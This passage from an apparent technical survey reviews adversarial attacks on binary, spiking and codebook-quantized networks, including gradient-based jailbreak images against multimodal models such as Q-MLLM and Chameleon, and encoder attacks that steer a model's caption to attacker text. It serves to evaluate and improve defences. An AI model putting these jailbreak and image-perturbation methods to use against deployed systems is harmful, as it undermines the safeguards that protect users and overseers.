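3. Solve a small integer programme for the outputs of the layer below that would achieve as many of these aims as possible. Among equally good solutions, prefer the one that changes the fewest neurons. Repeat down to the first hidden layer.
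4. Solve for a perturbation within the budget that brings the first layer as close as possible to its desired outputs.
5. Run the perturbed image through the real network, keep the perturbation if it helped the target class, and start again.

Each of these problems covers a single layer and takes seconds to solve, but IProp is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with FGSM repeated over many small steps, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with two to five hidden layers. IProp changed more predictions for nearly every network and budget, and on the smallest networks it came close to the exact solver. FGSM was therefore missing adversarial examples that existed within the budget, and it improved little after about 30 seconds. But the comparison may overstate IProp's advantage, because FGSM took its gradient from a copy of the network with smooth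 activations, whose outputs could differ greatly from the real ones. If FGSM also ran this copy forward, it used the cruder method that worked poorly against thermometer encoding.

### Repairing the gradient by rescaling

*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) showed that a gradient attack can succeed on much larger binary networks after one small change. Gupta and Ajanthan studied networks with only binary weights and networks with both binary weights and binary activations. The figures here are for the second kind unless stated otherwise.

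They first checked for masking on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Two results suggested masking, since running PGD for more steps did not strengthen the attack, and adversarial images built for an ordinary network worked better than white-box PGD. A larger budget did strengthen the attack, as expected without masking. Restarting PGD from 20 random points instead of one lowered a binary VGG-16's accuracy from 78% to 59%, while a single start reduced an ordinary VGG-16's accuracy to almost zero.

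Gupta and Ajanthan traced the problem to the size of the class scores, as Galloway's group had. Their remedy multiplies all the scores by a positive number β before the softmax. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network's answers do too. The gradient of the loss for the pixels becomes

(p − y) · β · J

where p is the list of probabilities after rescaling, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J describes how fast each score changes with each pixel. If β is too large, p equals y and the gradient vanishes. If β is close to zero, the factor β makes it vanish. One of their two methods sets β so that βJ neither stretches nor shrinks changes on average, and lowers it further if p is still too close to y. The other tries 100 values for each image and picks the one for which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the input.

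The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after rescaling with the first method.

| Binary network | FGSM | FGSM, rescaled | PGD | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.8 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 79.9 | 16.0 | 78.0 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.2 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 37.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All four networks have binary activations, but ordinary PGD left one with 78% accuracy and two with less than 1%, so binary activations alone can't explain the 78%. Rescaling the scores leaves every rounding step in place, yet the attack then succeeded almost every time. The straight-through gradient was good enough for the attack once the scores no longer masked it.

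Exact zeros in the gradient only partly explain why rescaling improves PGD. In a ResNet-18 with only binary weights, many entries of the gradient were zero before rescaling. But rescaling still improved PGD on the ResNet-18 with binary activations, where practically no entries were zero. This is likely because the gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so shrinking the scores spreads the weight over more classes and changes the direction of the attack.

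Rescaled PGD also beat attacks designed to avoid bad gradients. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs, left the binary ResNet-18 with 21% accuracy and the VGG-16 with 17%. On a small MNIST network, rescaled PGD changed more predictions than IProp at every budget tested. Gupta and Ajanthan also report that binary networks for ImageNet usually have scaling factors in every layer and full precision in the first and last layers, and that ordinary PGD defeats these networks completely.

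### Spiking networks and the choice of surrogate

To train a spiking network, researchers replace the zero slope of each neuron's output with a surrogate gradient, usually a bump centred on the firing threshold. A common choice is a triangle:

slope = max(0, γ − |v − V|) / γ²

where v is the membrane potential, V the threshold and γ the width. If the potential is 0.3 below the threshold, the slope is 0.7 for γ = 1, 0.3 for γ = 3 and zero for γ = 0.25. With a narrow surrogate, most neurons contribute nothing to the gradient. With a wide one, the gradient includes many neurons that a small perturbation could never push over the threshold.

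The surrogate is only used during training, so an attacker can use a different one. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker's choice of surrogate matters. They used FGSM with a budget of 8/255 to attack an adversarially trained spiking network that had 89.5% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

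| Surrogate in the attack | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator | 88.8 |
| Triangle, γ = 0.25 | 84.0 |
| Triangle, γ = 1, as in training | 54.8 |
| Exponential curve, best setting | 50.4 |
| All 19 surrogates together | 41.1 |

The network would have seemed almost immune if attacked only with the straight-through estimator, the usual first choice against a quantizer. The ensemble counts an image as robust only if the attack fails with all 19 surrogates. It is stronger than its best member because different surrogates succeed on different images. Using only the surrogate from training, as many studies of spiking networks do, overstates accuracy by 14 points compared with the ensemble. The ensemble lowered accuracy to 26.1% with ten steps of PGD and to 21.1% with AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size.

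*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) fits a single surrogate to the network under attack. The surrogate is a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation of the network's membrane potentials. Its peak is half a standard deviation above the threshold, because most potentials are below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

On a spiking ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 79.6% of images with the fitted surrogate and on 52.4% with the surrogate used in training. With other fixed surrogates, it succeeded on 27% to 69%. PGD with the fitted surrogate succeeded on every image. On a spiking transformer for ImageNet, an older attack that computes gradients from average firing rates succeeded on less than 3% of images, while PGD with the fitted surrogate succeeded on all of them.

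Adversarial training remained partly effective. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 90.7% clean accuracy, PGD's success rate rose from 28% with the training surrogate to 62% with the fitted one. If these rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy fell from about 65% to 34%.

### Binary inputs from event cameras

Spiking networks often process data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures. Many chips for spiking networks accept only 0 or 1 at each position and time step. The input is then discrete too, so the attacker can only flip values.

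*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* also presents an attack for this case, with a budget measured in flips. It uses the gradient from the fitted surrogate to list the ten most promising flips, tries each one on the real network, and keeps those that reduce the correct class's lead. It repeats this with longer lists until the network gives a wrong answer. Finally, it sorts the flips by their measured effect and undoes as many of the weakest as it can without restoring the right answer. GCG searches for jailbreak text in a similar way.

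With no limit on flips, the attack succeeded on all 100 correctly classified recordings tested from each dataset. On CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, half of the attacks needed no more than 303 flips. With fewer than 800 flips, or 0.24% of the input, the attack succeeded on 82% of recordings. Among earlier attacks, SpikeFool succeeded on at most 70% under the same limit, and two others on at most 4%. On recordings of hand gestures, the new attack succeeded on 52% with fewer than 800 flips. Making both the inputs and the activations binary therefore protected the networks much less against the new attack than against the older ones.

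### Local learning rules

Ordinary backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Some researchers prefer local learning rules, which are closer to biology and easier to run on a chip. In feedback alignment, for example, the error travels back through fixed random weights instead. The network still learns because its forward weights adapt to the random ones.

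Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, found that networks trained by local learning seemed more robust than others when the attack used the same random feedback as the training. When they replaced the true weights with random ones in the backward pass, one layer at a time, FGSM grew weaker with each replacement. To strengthen the attack, they copied the trained weights into an identical network, computed the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation and used it against the original. A white-box attacker has everything this method requires. It was the strongest attack they tried on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and gesture recordings.

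The same false robustness appeared in networks without spikes, so the learning rule caused it, not discretization. Lin and Sengupta found that spiking networks withstood the improved FGSM better than continuous ones, which they attribute to the discretized activations. But the attack on the continuous networks used exact gradients, while the attack on the spiking networks still needed a surrogate and used neither an ensemble nor a fitted surrogate. The remaining gap could therefore come from a weaker attack on the spiking networks.

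### Evidence for real robustness

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report natural robustness in SEW-ResNet, a spiking design with shortcuts between layers. With no defence, their best CIFAR-10 network scored 40.6% under seven steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 22.7% for SNN-RAT, a form of adversarial training for spiking networks. However, its clean accuracy was much lower, at 73.3% compared with 92.7% for SNN-RAT.

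They attribute the robustness to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. Much of the sparsity came from max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch. Replacing it with average pooling lowered accuracy under PGD to 33.3% and raised clean accuracy to 75.3%. Some of the robustness from max pooling could be real, since a small change to any value but the largest doesn't change the output. But a sparse gradient can also make an attack fail on a network that is not robust.

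To rule out masking, Luu and Luu checked that the gradients stayed a similar size from layer to layer. This excludes vanishing gradients, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. They concede that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results, because SEW-ResNet did relatively worse under FGSM than under the stronger PGD. An attack with many surrogates would be a better check. Deeper versions of Spiking-ResNet, a related design, were not comparably robust, so even on these figures spikes alone are not enough for robustness.

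Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, apply the margin condition to spiking neurons. They argue that neurons with potentials close to the threshold are the weak point, because a small disturbance can switch them on or off. If the disturbance is random with a standard deviation of 0.1, a neuron 0.1 away from its threshold flips with a probability of 16%, and one 0.3 away with a probability of 0.1%. They add a penalty to the training loss for every neuron within a distance δ of its threshold:

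max(0, δ − |v − V|)

The penalty starts near zero and grows during training, because a strong penalty at the start keeps the network from learning. Some neurons have to stay close to the threshold for the network to do its task. Training adds noise to these neurons so that their chance of spiking changes gradually near the threshold. Wang and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods against several attacks, with no extra computation when the network runs.

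Two mechanisms could explain the gain. The larger margin gives real protection if earlier layers don't amplify the perturbation. But the surrogate's slope is also largest near the threshold, so the same penalty shrinks the gradient that an attacker computes. Wang and colleagues count this smaller gradient as a second benefit, since their bound on attack strength depends on its size. However, the surrogate is part of the attacker's method, not the network. Attacks that use wider surrogates or no gradient could separate the two effects.

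### Comparison with continuous networks

Adversarial training gives both continuous and discrete networks some lasting robustness. It is less clear whether discrete activations add to it, and there is little evidence for binary ones. Galloway and colleagues trained MNIST networks on PGD images and tested them under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The largest binary network reached 85.6% accuracy and its full-precision counterpart reached 85%, but FGSM is too weak an attack to show whether binary activations help. Gupta and Ajanthan used stronger attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but only the weights of their binary networks were binary, while the activations were continuous. Binary weights lowered accuracy from about 47% to between 39% and 42%.

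Schmolli and colleagues provide the closest comparison for spiking networks. They adversarially trained a continuous network, copied its weights into a spiking network of the same design, and adversarially trained the spiking network further. They used AutoPGD to attack the CIFAR-10 networks, which keep only a tenth of their connections to save memory, and ten steps of PGD to attack the networks for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Attacks on the spiking networks used the ensemble of surrogates. The table gives percentage accuracy.

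| Network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, continuous | 92.3 | 79.5 | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, spiking | 89.5 | 62.6 | 47.9 | 21.1 |
| TinyImageNet, continuous | 57.7 | 39.6 | 23.5 | – |
| TinyImageNet, spiking | 58.0 | 25.8 | 8.9 | – |

On TinyImageNet, where the two networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, the spiking network is about 14 points less accurate under attack at both budgets. On CIFAR-10, it is much less accurate at the two smaller budgets but slightly more accurate at 8/255, four times the budget used in training. It also had a small lead at 8/255 under Square Attack, which works the same way on both kinds of network, with 36.3% accuracy after 5,000 queries against 32.7% for the continuous network. The continuous network was more accurate when the attacker had only 500 or 1,000 queries.

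The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes, because the continuous networks were trained against ten-step PGD, while the spiking networks were trained further with a single-step attack. Stronger adversarial training of the continuous network also made its spiking copy more robust. With a training budget of 8/255 and a heavier weight on robustness, the spiking CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the PGD ensemble at 8/255 rose from 26.1% to 40.0%, while its clean accuracy fell to 83.2%.

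## Vector-quantized image tokens in multimodal models

Binary and spiking networks round each activation separately. Many multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, instead use a learned codebook to turn an image into a sequence of codes for the language model. Most designers wanted one model that could handle images and text in the same way, but a codebook also puts a quantizer between the attacker's pixels and the language model. Published results range from complete protection to none, and much of the difference comes from how each attack handled the quantizer's lack of a gradient.

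### Q-MLLM

Zhao and colleagues added codebooks specifically as a defence. Their model, Q-MLLM, follows the design of LLaVA-1.5, an open model in which an image encoder called CLIP supplies a language model with visual information. CLIP divides an image into 576 patches and produces one vector for each, plus one vector that summarizes the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 passes on the patch vectors as continuous values and discards the summary. Q-MLLM quantizes both:

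- The patch quantizer replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 codes. The language model receives only these codes.
- The semantic quantizer replaces the summary vector with the nearest of 128 codes. This code decides whether the model refuses the image outright.

Zhao and colleagues set up the refusals by running the model on 500 harmless images and about 50 images from each of seven harmful categories, such as guns and pornography. If more than 60% of the images assigned to a code came from one harmful category, the model refuses every later image with that code. With this filter, Q-MLLM withstood 75.9% of harmful images on average and wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. The filter depends on a single code, so an attacker would only have to move one vector into another cell. Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on unaltered images, so how far the vector would have to move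 is unknown.

The jailbreak tests used four attacks. ImgJP and VAA are white-box attacks that use gradients to optimize an image until the model complies with harmful requests. The other two need no gradients. FigStep writes the forbidden request into the picture, and MM-SafetyBench uses generated pictures of harmful subjects. The table gives the defence success rate, the percentage of attempts that did not produce a harmful answer. CAT is a defence that adversarially trains the language model without adding a codebook.

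| Attack | Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | CAT | Q-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 8/255 | 58.5 | 99.0 | 100 |
| ImgJP | 16/255 | 54.4 | 84.0 | 100 |
| ImgJP | Unlimited | 26.2 | 83.1 | 100 |
| VAA | Unlimited | 50.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| FigStep | – | 43.0 | 88.6 | 96.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | – | 64.8 | 58.2 | 96.5 |

Q-MLLM's 98.4% average counts ImgJP three times, though counting each attack once lowers it only to 97.7%. The larger problem is that four of the six results come from gradient attacks, which a quantizer can disable without making the model any safer.

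A missing gradient can't explain the results for FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantization blurs the harmful content in the picture. That may be part of the reason, but Q-MLLM scored 19.4 on a test of reading text in images, compared with 21.2 for LLaVA-1.5, so most written text evidently survives. The two systems may also use different language models, since Zhao and colleagues list Vicuna for LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 2 for Q-MLLM. A language model that refuses more readily would raise every figure in the last column, whether or not the codebook helped.

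### The unlimited attack that never succeeds

Zhao and colleagues attribute the results against ImgJP to a stop-gradient operation in the quantizer, which they describe as "fundamentally blocking the end-to-end gradient path required for adversarial optimization". They are describing obfuscated gradients. They also argue that the codebook absorbs small changes, but this can't protect a model from an attacker who is allowed to change every pixel by any amount.

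The failure of an unlimited attack is a warning sign of a hidden gradient. For an image classifier, this evidence is nearly conclusive. It is weaker for a jailbreak, because a language model might refuse a harmful request whatever image accompanies it. CAT, for example, has no quantizer to block the gradient, yet it withstood 83% of unlimited ImgJP attacks.

Other details in the table make it more likely that the ImgJP attack was broken. Removing the limit on changes to the image more than halved LLaVA-1.5's defence success rate compared with a budget of 16/255, and it weakened CAT too, but the budget made no difference on Q-MLLM. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench each succeeded against Q-MLLM in about 3.5% of attempts without using the model's weights. ImgJP used the weights and could have produced any picture, yet it never succeeded. The comparison is inexact because the requests differed. But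 Q-MLLM refused all the harmful prompts from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench when they were given as text alone, so some pictures do weaken its refusals.

VAA had no visible effect either. It failed on 39 of 40 requests (97.5%), and Q-MLLM also answered the other one when given no picture. After Zhao's group edited the language model to refuse that request, the failure rate rose to 100%. The result would be the same whether Q-MLLM resisted every picture or the attack had no useful gradient.

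Zhao and colleagues' plots of the attack's progress also fit poorly with their explanation. Against LLaVA-1.5, the attacker's loss fell steadily. Against Q-MLLM, with steps of 1/255, it fell for about 250 steps and then stopped. A fully blocked gradient would have left the pixels where they started, so some signal must have reached them. With steps of 0.5/255, the loss hardly moved, which they attribute to steps too small to leave a cell. But over 2,000 steps of that size, a pixel that kept moving in one direction could cross the full range from black to white almost four times. The smaller steps could fail if the gradient was zero for most pixels or kept changing direction, and neither would show that no harmful image exists.

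To train the layer before the quantizer on the language model's errors, Zhao and colleagues used an approximate gradient through the codebook. Their threat model gives the attacker full access to the model, so the attacker could use the same approximation and carry the gradient back through CLIP to the pixels.

The paper reports no attacks adapted to the quantizer, such as one that uses a straight-through gradient. It also doesn't test gradient-free random search, and Zhao and colleagues say they can't guarantee robustness against it. They expect such a search to be difficult because the model is large and the attacker can reach only 16,000 patch codes. But the attacker chooses a combination of 576 codes, which allows far more than 16,000 possible inputs. In the model card for a later version, Zhao and colleagues again report 98.4% against jailbreaks and credit the stop-gradient, but they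 don't mention an adaptive test. No later paper appears to have run one, so the 100% result applies only to attacks that were not designed for this defence.

### A shortcut around Chameleon's tokenizer

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) presents the kind of attack that is missing for Q-MLLM, but against Chameleon, a family of open models that treat text and images as one sequence of tokens. Chameleon's tokenizer turns an image into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each and replaces each vector with a code from a codebook. The codebook has 8,192 codes, according to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024).

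Rando and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate the quantizer smoothly. It takes the vectors from just before the codebook and produces an input for the language model, so a gradient can flow from the model's answer back to the pixels. They tried two versions:

- The embedding shortcut predicts the embedding that the language model would look up for the chosen code. Its output can be any list of 4,096 numbers, including lists that match no code.
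- The one-hot shortcut predicts a probability for each token and feeds the language model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If one token has a probability of 1, the average is that token's own embedding.

The attack optimized a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on how far the image could depart from an ordinary picture. Without an attack, 2.5% of the requests produced a harmful answer. The table gives the percentage that did so under attack, first with the shortcut in place and then with the real quantizer restored.

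| Version | Shortcut in place | Real quantizer restored |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| One-hot shortcut | 71.3 | 47.5 |

The figures of about 70% come from a modified model. In an ordinary Chameleon, every image passes through the codebook, and an attacker who could replace the codebook with another network could also write to the embeddings directly. The figures do show that the language model behind the codebook is easy to jailbreak with continuous inputs, and that a smooth imitation of the codebook provides a good enough gradient to find those inputs.

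The 0% shows only that these particular images failed, not that the quantizer is robust. The search probably relied on embeddings that the real quantizer never produces, because they lie between codes or far from all of them. Attacks on thermometer encoding were also weaker when the forward pass used a stand-in.

Of the four figures, only the 47.5% shows a weakness in the unmodified model. For 38 of the 80 requests, an image exists whose actual codes jailbreak Chameleon. This is a lower bound, because Rando and colleagues don't report a search that ran the real quantizer forward and used the shortcut only for the gradient. Such a search would have rejected images that worked only on the imitation, and might have found others that worked on the real quantizer.

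The bound also depends on a setting called the temperature. The trained one-hot shortcut gave almost all the probability to one token, which left hardly any gradient toward the others. Large class scores hid the gradient of binary networks in a similar way. Rando and colleagues spread the probability out by dividing the shortcut's scores by the temperature. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

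| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in place | 12.9 | 25.6 | 34.7 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.6 |
| Real quantizer restored | 0.0 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

At low temperatures, the gradient is too weak to guide the search. At high temperatures, the model receives a blend of many tokens, and an attack that succeeds on the blend may fail when the real quantizer chooses a single code. A tester who tried only a temperature of 1 or 10 would have measured a 0% attack success rate on the real model, the same rate that Zhao and colleagues found for ImgJP on Q-MLLM.

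With Chameleon's real quantizer in place, the best jailbreak images succeeded less often than GCG's text suffixes, which worked on 63.8% of requests. The attacker could influence 1,024 image tokens and only 20 text tokens, although the image search used about a third as much computation. Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text, but their success rate of about 70% for images was measured with the shortcut in place of the quantizer. The codebook therefore seems to make images a less effective route than they would otherwise be, at least against this first attempt at a search.

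The images were also of little use to an attacker who lacked the target model's weights. Images optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon never succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter one, and on a version of LLaVA they raised the success rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%. The experiment set no perturbation budget, so it can't show whether the codebook absorbs small changes to an ordinary photograph.

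Changing the language model itself had a larger effect. Rando and colleagues used text alone to apply Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model's internal activations so that harmful answers break down. They then optimized new images against the protected model. Even with the shortcut in place, the success rate was 0% for the one-hot version and 3.8% for the embedding version, not counting answers that had collapsed into strings of special characters. An attacker who can alter activations doesn't need an image, and that approach succeeded on 81.3% of requests against the unprotected Chameleon.

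### Attacks on the encoder

Small perturbations are the subject of Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. They studied tokenizers that other researchers had built for image generation and understanding, with no thought of security. Two of these are parts of larger systems:

- TiTok turns an image into 128 codes from a codebook of 8,192. FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text, uses it as its image encoder.
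- UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 codes each. It can classify images by comparing them with written labels, and it also supplies images to a version of the language model Llama 2.

Their simplest attack ignores the codebook. It looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that moves the encoder's output vectors hᵢ as far as possible:

maximize Σ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

This formula uses only values computed before the quantizer, so the attacker doesn't need labels, gradients through the quantizer, or access to the model that will use the codes. If the vectors move far enough, their codes change. On UniTok, with a budget of only 2/255, this attack lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 0.0% on ImageNet and from 99.2% to 7.1% on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset.

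The stronger attack targets the whole system and uses the straight-through estimator at the quantizer. For classification, Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three image collections for UniTok, two classification and two retrieval tasks for FuseLIP, and three sets of questions about images for UniTok with Llama 2.

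| System | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| UniTok with Llama 2 | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

These budgets, 2/255 and 4/255, are one quarter and one half of the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10. A learned codebook between the pixels and the rest of the model gave almost no protection even against changes this small.

FuseLIP's results with TiTok are particularly hard to reconcile with the argument that a narrow bottleneck removes adversarial changes by itself. TiTok reduces an image to 128 codes of 13 bits each, or 1,664 bits in total. The original 256 × 256 pixel image takes up about 1.6 million bits, roughly 945 times as many. An attack at 2/255 still reduced FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette from 93.6% to 2.6%.

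The results also bear on Q-MLLM, because Zhao and colleagues built its later version on UniTok. An attacker could target UniTok's encoder without a gradient from the language model or through the codebooks. In one test, Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered photographs by at most 4/255 so that their vectors approached those of another image. The language model then described the other image, for example captioning a photograph of fruit as a resting dog. This is not a jailbreak, and Q-MLLM's training may have changed how it responds. But the test shows that UniTok's codebooks don't stop small perturbations from controlling which image the language model describes.

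### How many codes change

Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted how many of TiTok's 128 codes changed under the attack on the encoder. They separated attacks that changed FuseLIP's answer from those that did not. The table covers the smaller and larger versions of FuseLIP.

| Version | Budget | Codes changed, successful attacks | Codes changed, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
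| Small | 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| Large | 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| Large | 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, even a failed attack changed about 125 of the 128 codes. The perturbation can therefore move almost every encoder vector further than its margin, the distance to the edge of its cell, so the quantizer absorbs almost none of the change. When these attacks fail, it must be because the rest of the model can still give the right answer from an almost entirely new set of codes.

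Many of the new codes probably stand for something similar to the old ones, so which codes the attacker reaches matters more than how many change. On Imagenette with a budget of 2/255, the large FuseLIP kept 70.5% accuracy under the attack that only pushes vectors away from their starting points, but 2.6% under the attack on the whole system, which selects changes that mislead the classifier. A defender therefore can't infer robustness from the number of changed codes. Even if one attack changes few codes, a better attack might find a few that matter.

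### Adversarial training of the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then trained the encoders to resist. At each step, they searched for the perturbation that moved the encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean image, and adjusted the weights to reduce that distance. They left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. One pass through ImageNet, without labels, was enough to produce these average accuracies for UniTok, in per cent:

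| Budget used in training | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |

Training with a budget of 8/255 raised accuracy under the smaller attack from zero to 65.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points. The test used the same straight-through attack that had defeated the original encoder, so the gain doesn't come from a new obstacle to the gradient. Training with larger budgets mostly reduced clean accuracy.

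The new encoder also works in systems it was not trained with. In UniTok with Llama 2, it raised question-answering accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 10.0% to 47.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.9% to 59.1%. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' examples, attackers could make the original system produce a caption of their choice, such as a request to transfer money, but the system with the new encoder still described the picture.

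Adversarially training TiTok's encoder and codebook together with an Imagenette classifier produced a tokenizer that transferred less well. The classifier kept 79.4% accuracy at 2/255, but with this tokenizer, FuseLIP's accuracy without any attack was only 31.8% and 15.2% on two retrieval tasks, compared with about 70% with the original. The rest of FuseLIP had been trained on the original tokenizer's codes, and the adversarial training had changed how the tokenizer used them.

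The attack on TiTok's encoder makes the trained encoders look more robust than they are. When the encoder was trained at 8/255 or more, this attack changed an average of 0.0 codes at both budgets. Yet attacking the whole system at 2/255 still lowered the average accuracy of the FuseLIP trained at 8/255 from 72.2% to 55.2%. The rest of FuseLIP receives only the codes, so the attack on the whole system must have changed codes that the simpler attack did not.

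The simpler encoder attack is also a weak test of UniTok. With the encoder trained at 8/255, ImageNet accuracy was 58.3% on clean images, 61.7% under the encoder attack at 2/255, and 40.3% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was higher under the encoder attack than on clean images perhaps because the two figures come from different samples. An encoder trained against one attack can become nearly immune to it while remaining vulnerable to others, as happened when Buckman's group trained thermometer encoding against LS-PGA. AutoAttack with a straight-through gradient is a much better test, but it might also miss some vulnerabilities, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried no other way to approximate the quantizer's gradient.

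### Codebooks used only in training

A codebook can also contribute to robustness without being part of the finished model. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, used one to make training images:

1. Pass an image through VQGAN, an autoencoder with a codebook, to get a reconstruction built from codes.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient for the reconstruction, and copy it to the original image as if the autoencoder were the identity.
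3. Move the original image one step in the direction that raises the loss, pass it through VQGAN again, and train the classifier on the result.

The perturbation changes some of the codes, so the training image differs from the original in texture and detail, not just in faint pixel noise. The trained classifier receives ordinary images and contains no quantizer, so any robustness it has can't come from rounding or a blocked gradient.

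Mao and colleagues' method raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 12.2% to 30.7% under FGSM. It also raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%, whereas ordinary adversarial training usually lowers it. FGSM is a weak attack, but Mao and colleagues also report gains under AutoAttack. Their method is not the strongest defence against FGSM. On a vision transformer, another training method, AdvProp, reached 72.4%, compared with 51.8% for theirs.

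Shrinking the codebook from 16,384 codes to 256 barely changed accuracy under FGSM, from 30.7% to 30.5%. Robustness was lowest when Mao and colleagues trained on VQGAN's reconstructions without the adversarial step, so the gain depended on choosing harmful changes during training.

The comparison also includes DrViT, a vision transformer that does use discrete codes when it runs. It had 45.8% accuracy under FGSM, about twice the 23.3% of a plain transformer. But a transformer without codes reached 44.3% with better-chosen training settings and image augmentation, so comparing DrViT only with the plain transformer can't show that the codes caused the improvement.

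### Separating the codebook from the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues kept UniTok's codebooks fixed while they changed the encoder, and accuracy at 2/255 went from 0.0% to 65.1%. The codebooks alone therefore don't protect, and the encoder's training is necessary. Whether the codebooks add anything to a trained encoder is still open, because half of the experiment is missing:

| Encoder | Without codebooks | With codebooks |
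|---|---|---|
| Original | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | Not tested | 65.1 |

The figure for the trained encoder without codebooks would show whether the codebooks help. If it is also about 65%, the encoder accounts for the whole effect. If it is clearly lower, rounding removes some of the movement that remains after training, as the margin condition predicts. If it is higher, the codebooks do harm by turning small movements into jumps, the same error amplification that Lin's group found in ordinary quantized networks.

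The robustness may come mostly from the encoder rather than the codebook, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted their training method from one that makes CLIP more robust, and CLIP's output is continuous. They suggest that the codebook helps because the trained encoder doesn't have to reproduce the original encoder's vectors exactly. Any vector in the right cell gives the same code, so the rest of the model works as before. They leave the effects of codebook size and code dimension on robustness to future research.

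A fair control without the quantizer would briefly retrain the later layers on the continuous vectors. Those layers have only ever received codes, so without retraining, the unfamiliar inputs might lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to attacks. The two versions should also have matching clean accuracy and face equally effective attacks. The continuous version has an exact gradient, but the discrete version should be tested with several substitute gradients, the attack on the encoder, and a gradient-free search. An image should count as robust only if all of these fail. Sorting the images by margin would give a second check on whether rounding contributes to robustness.

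For Q-MLLM, the equivalent control is a version that uses continuous patch vectors but keeps the same training, language model and semantic filter. If that version also refuses nearly everything, the language model or the filter explains the 100% result. If it is much easier to jailbreak with ImgJP, the next step is to attack the quantized version using the approximate gradient from its own training. Only a gap between the two versions that remains after that attack would be evidence that the codebook makes the model more robust.

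## Bottlenecks inside language models and jailbreak prompts

An image tokenizer quantizes images before the language model receives them, but not text, so a bottleneck must be inside the language model to affect jailbreak prompts. Researchers have built two kinds, codebooks and sparse autoencoders, mainly to make models easier to interpret. Since then, they appear to have tested only sparse autoencoders against jailbreak attacks.

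Discrete bottlenecks inside a language model might resist jailbreaks because they reduce the number of possible hidden states, so fewer prompts may lead to a forbidden answer. The argument for rounding pixels is different: rounding can absorb small changes to the input. Swapping one token replaces a whole embedding, so a quantizer in a language model has few small changes to absorb.

### Codebook features

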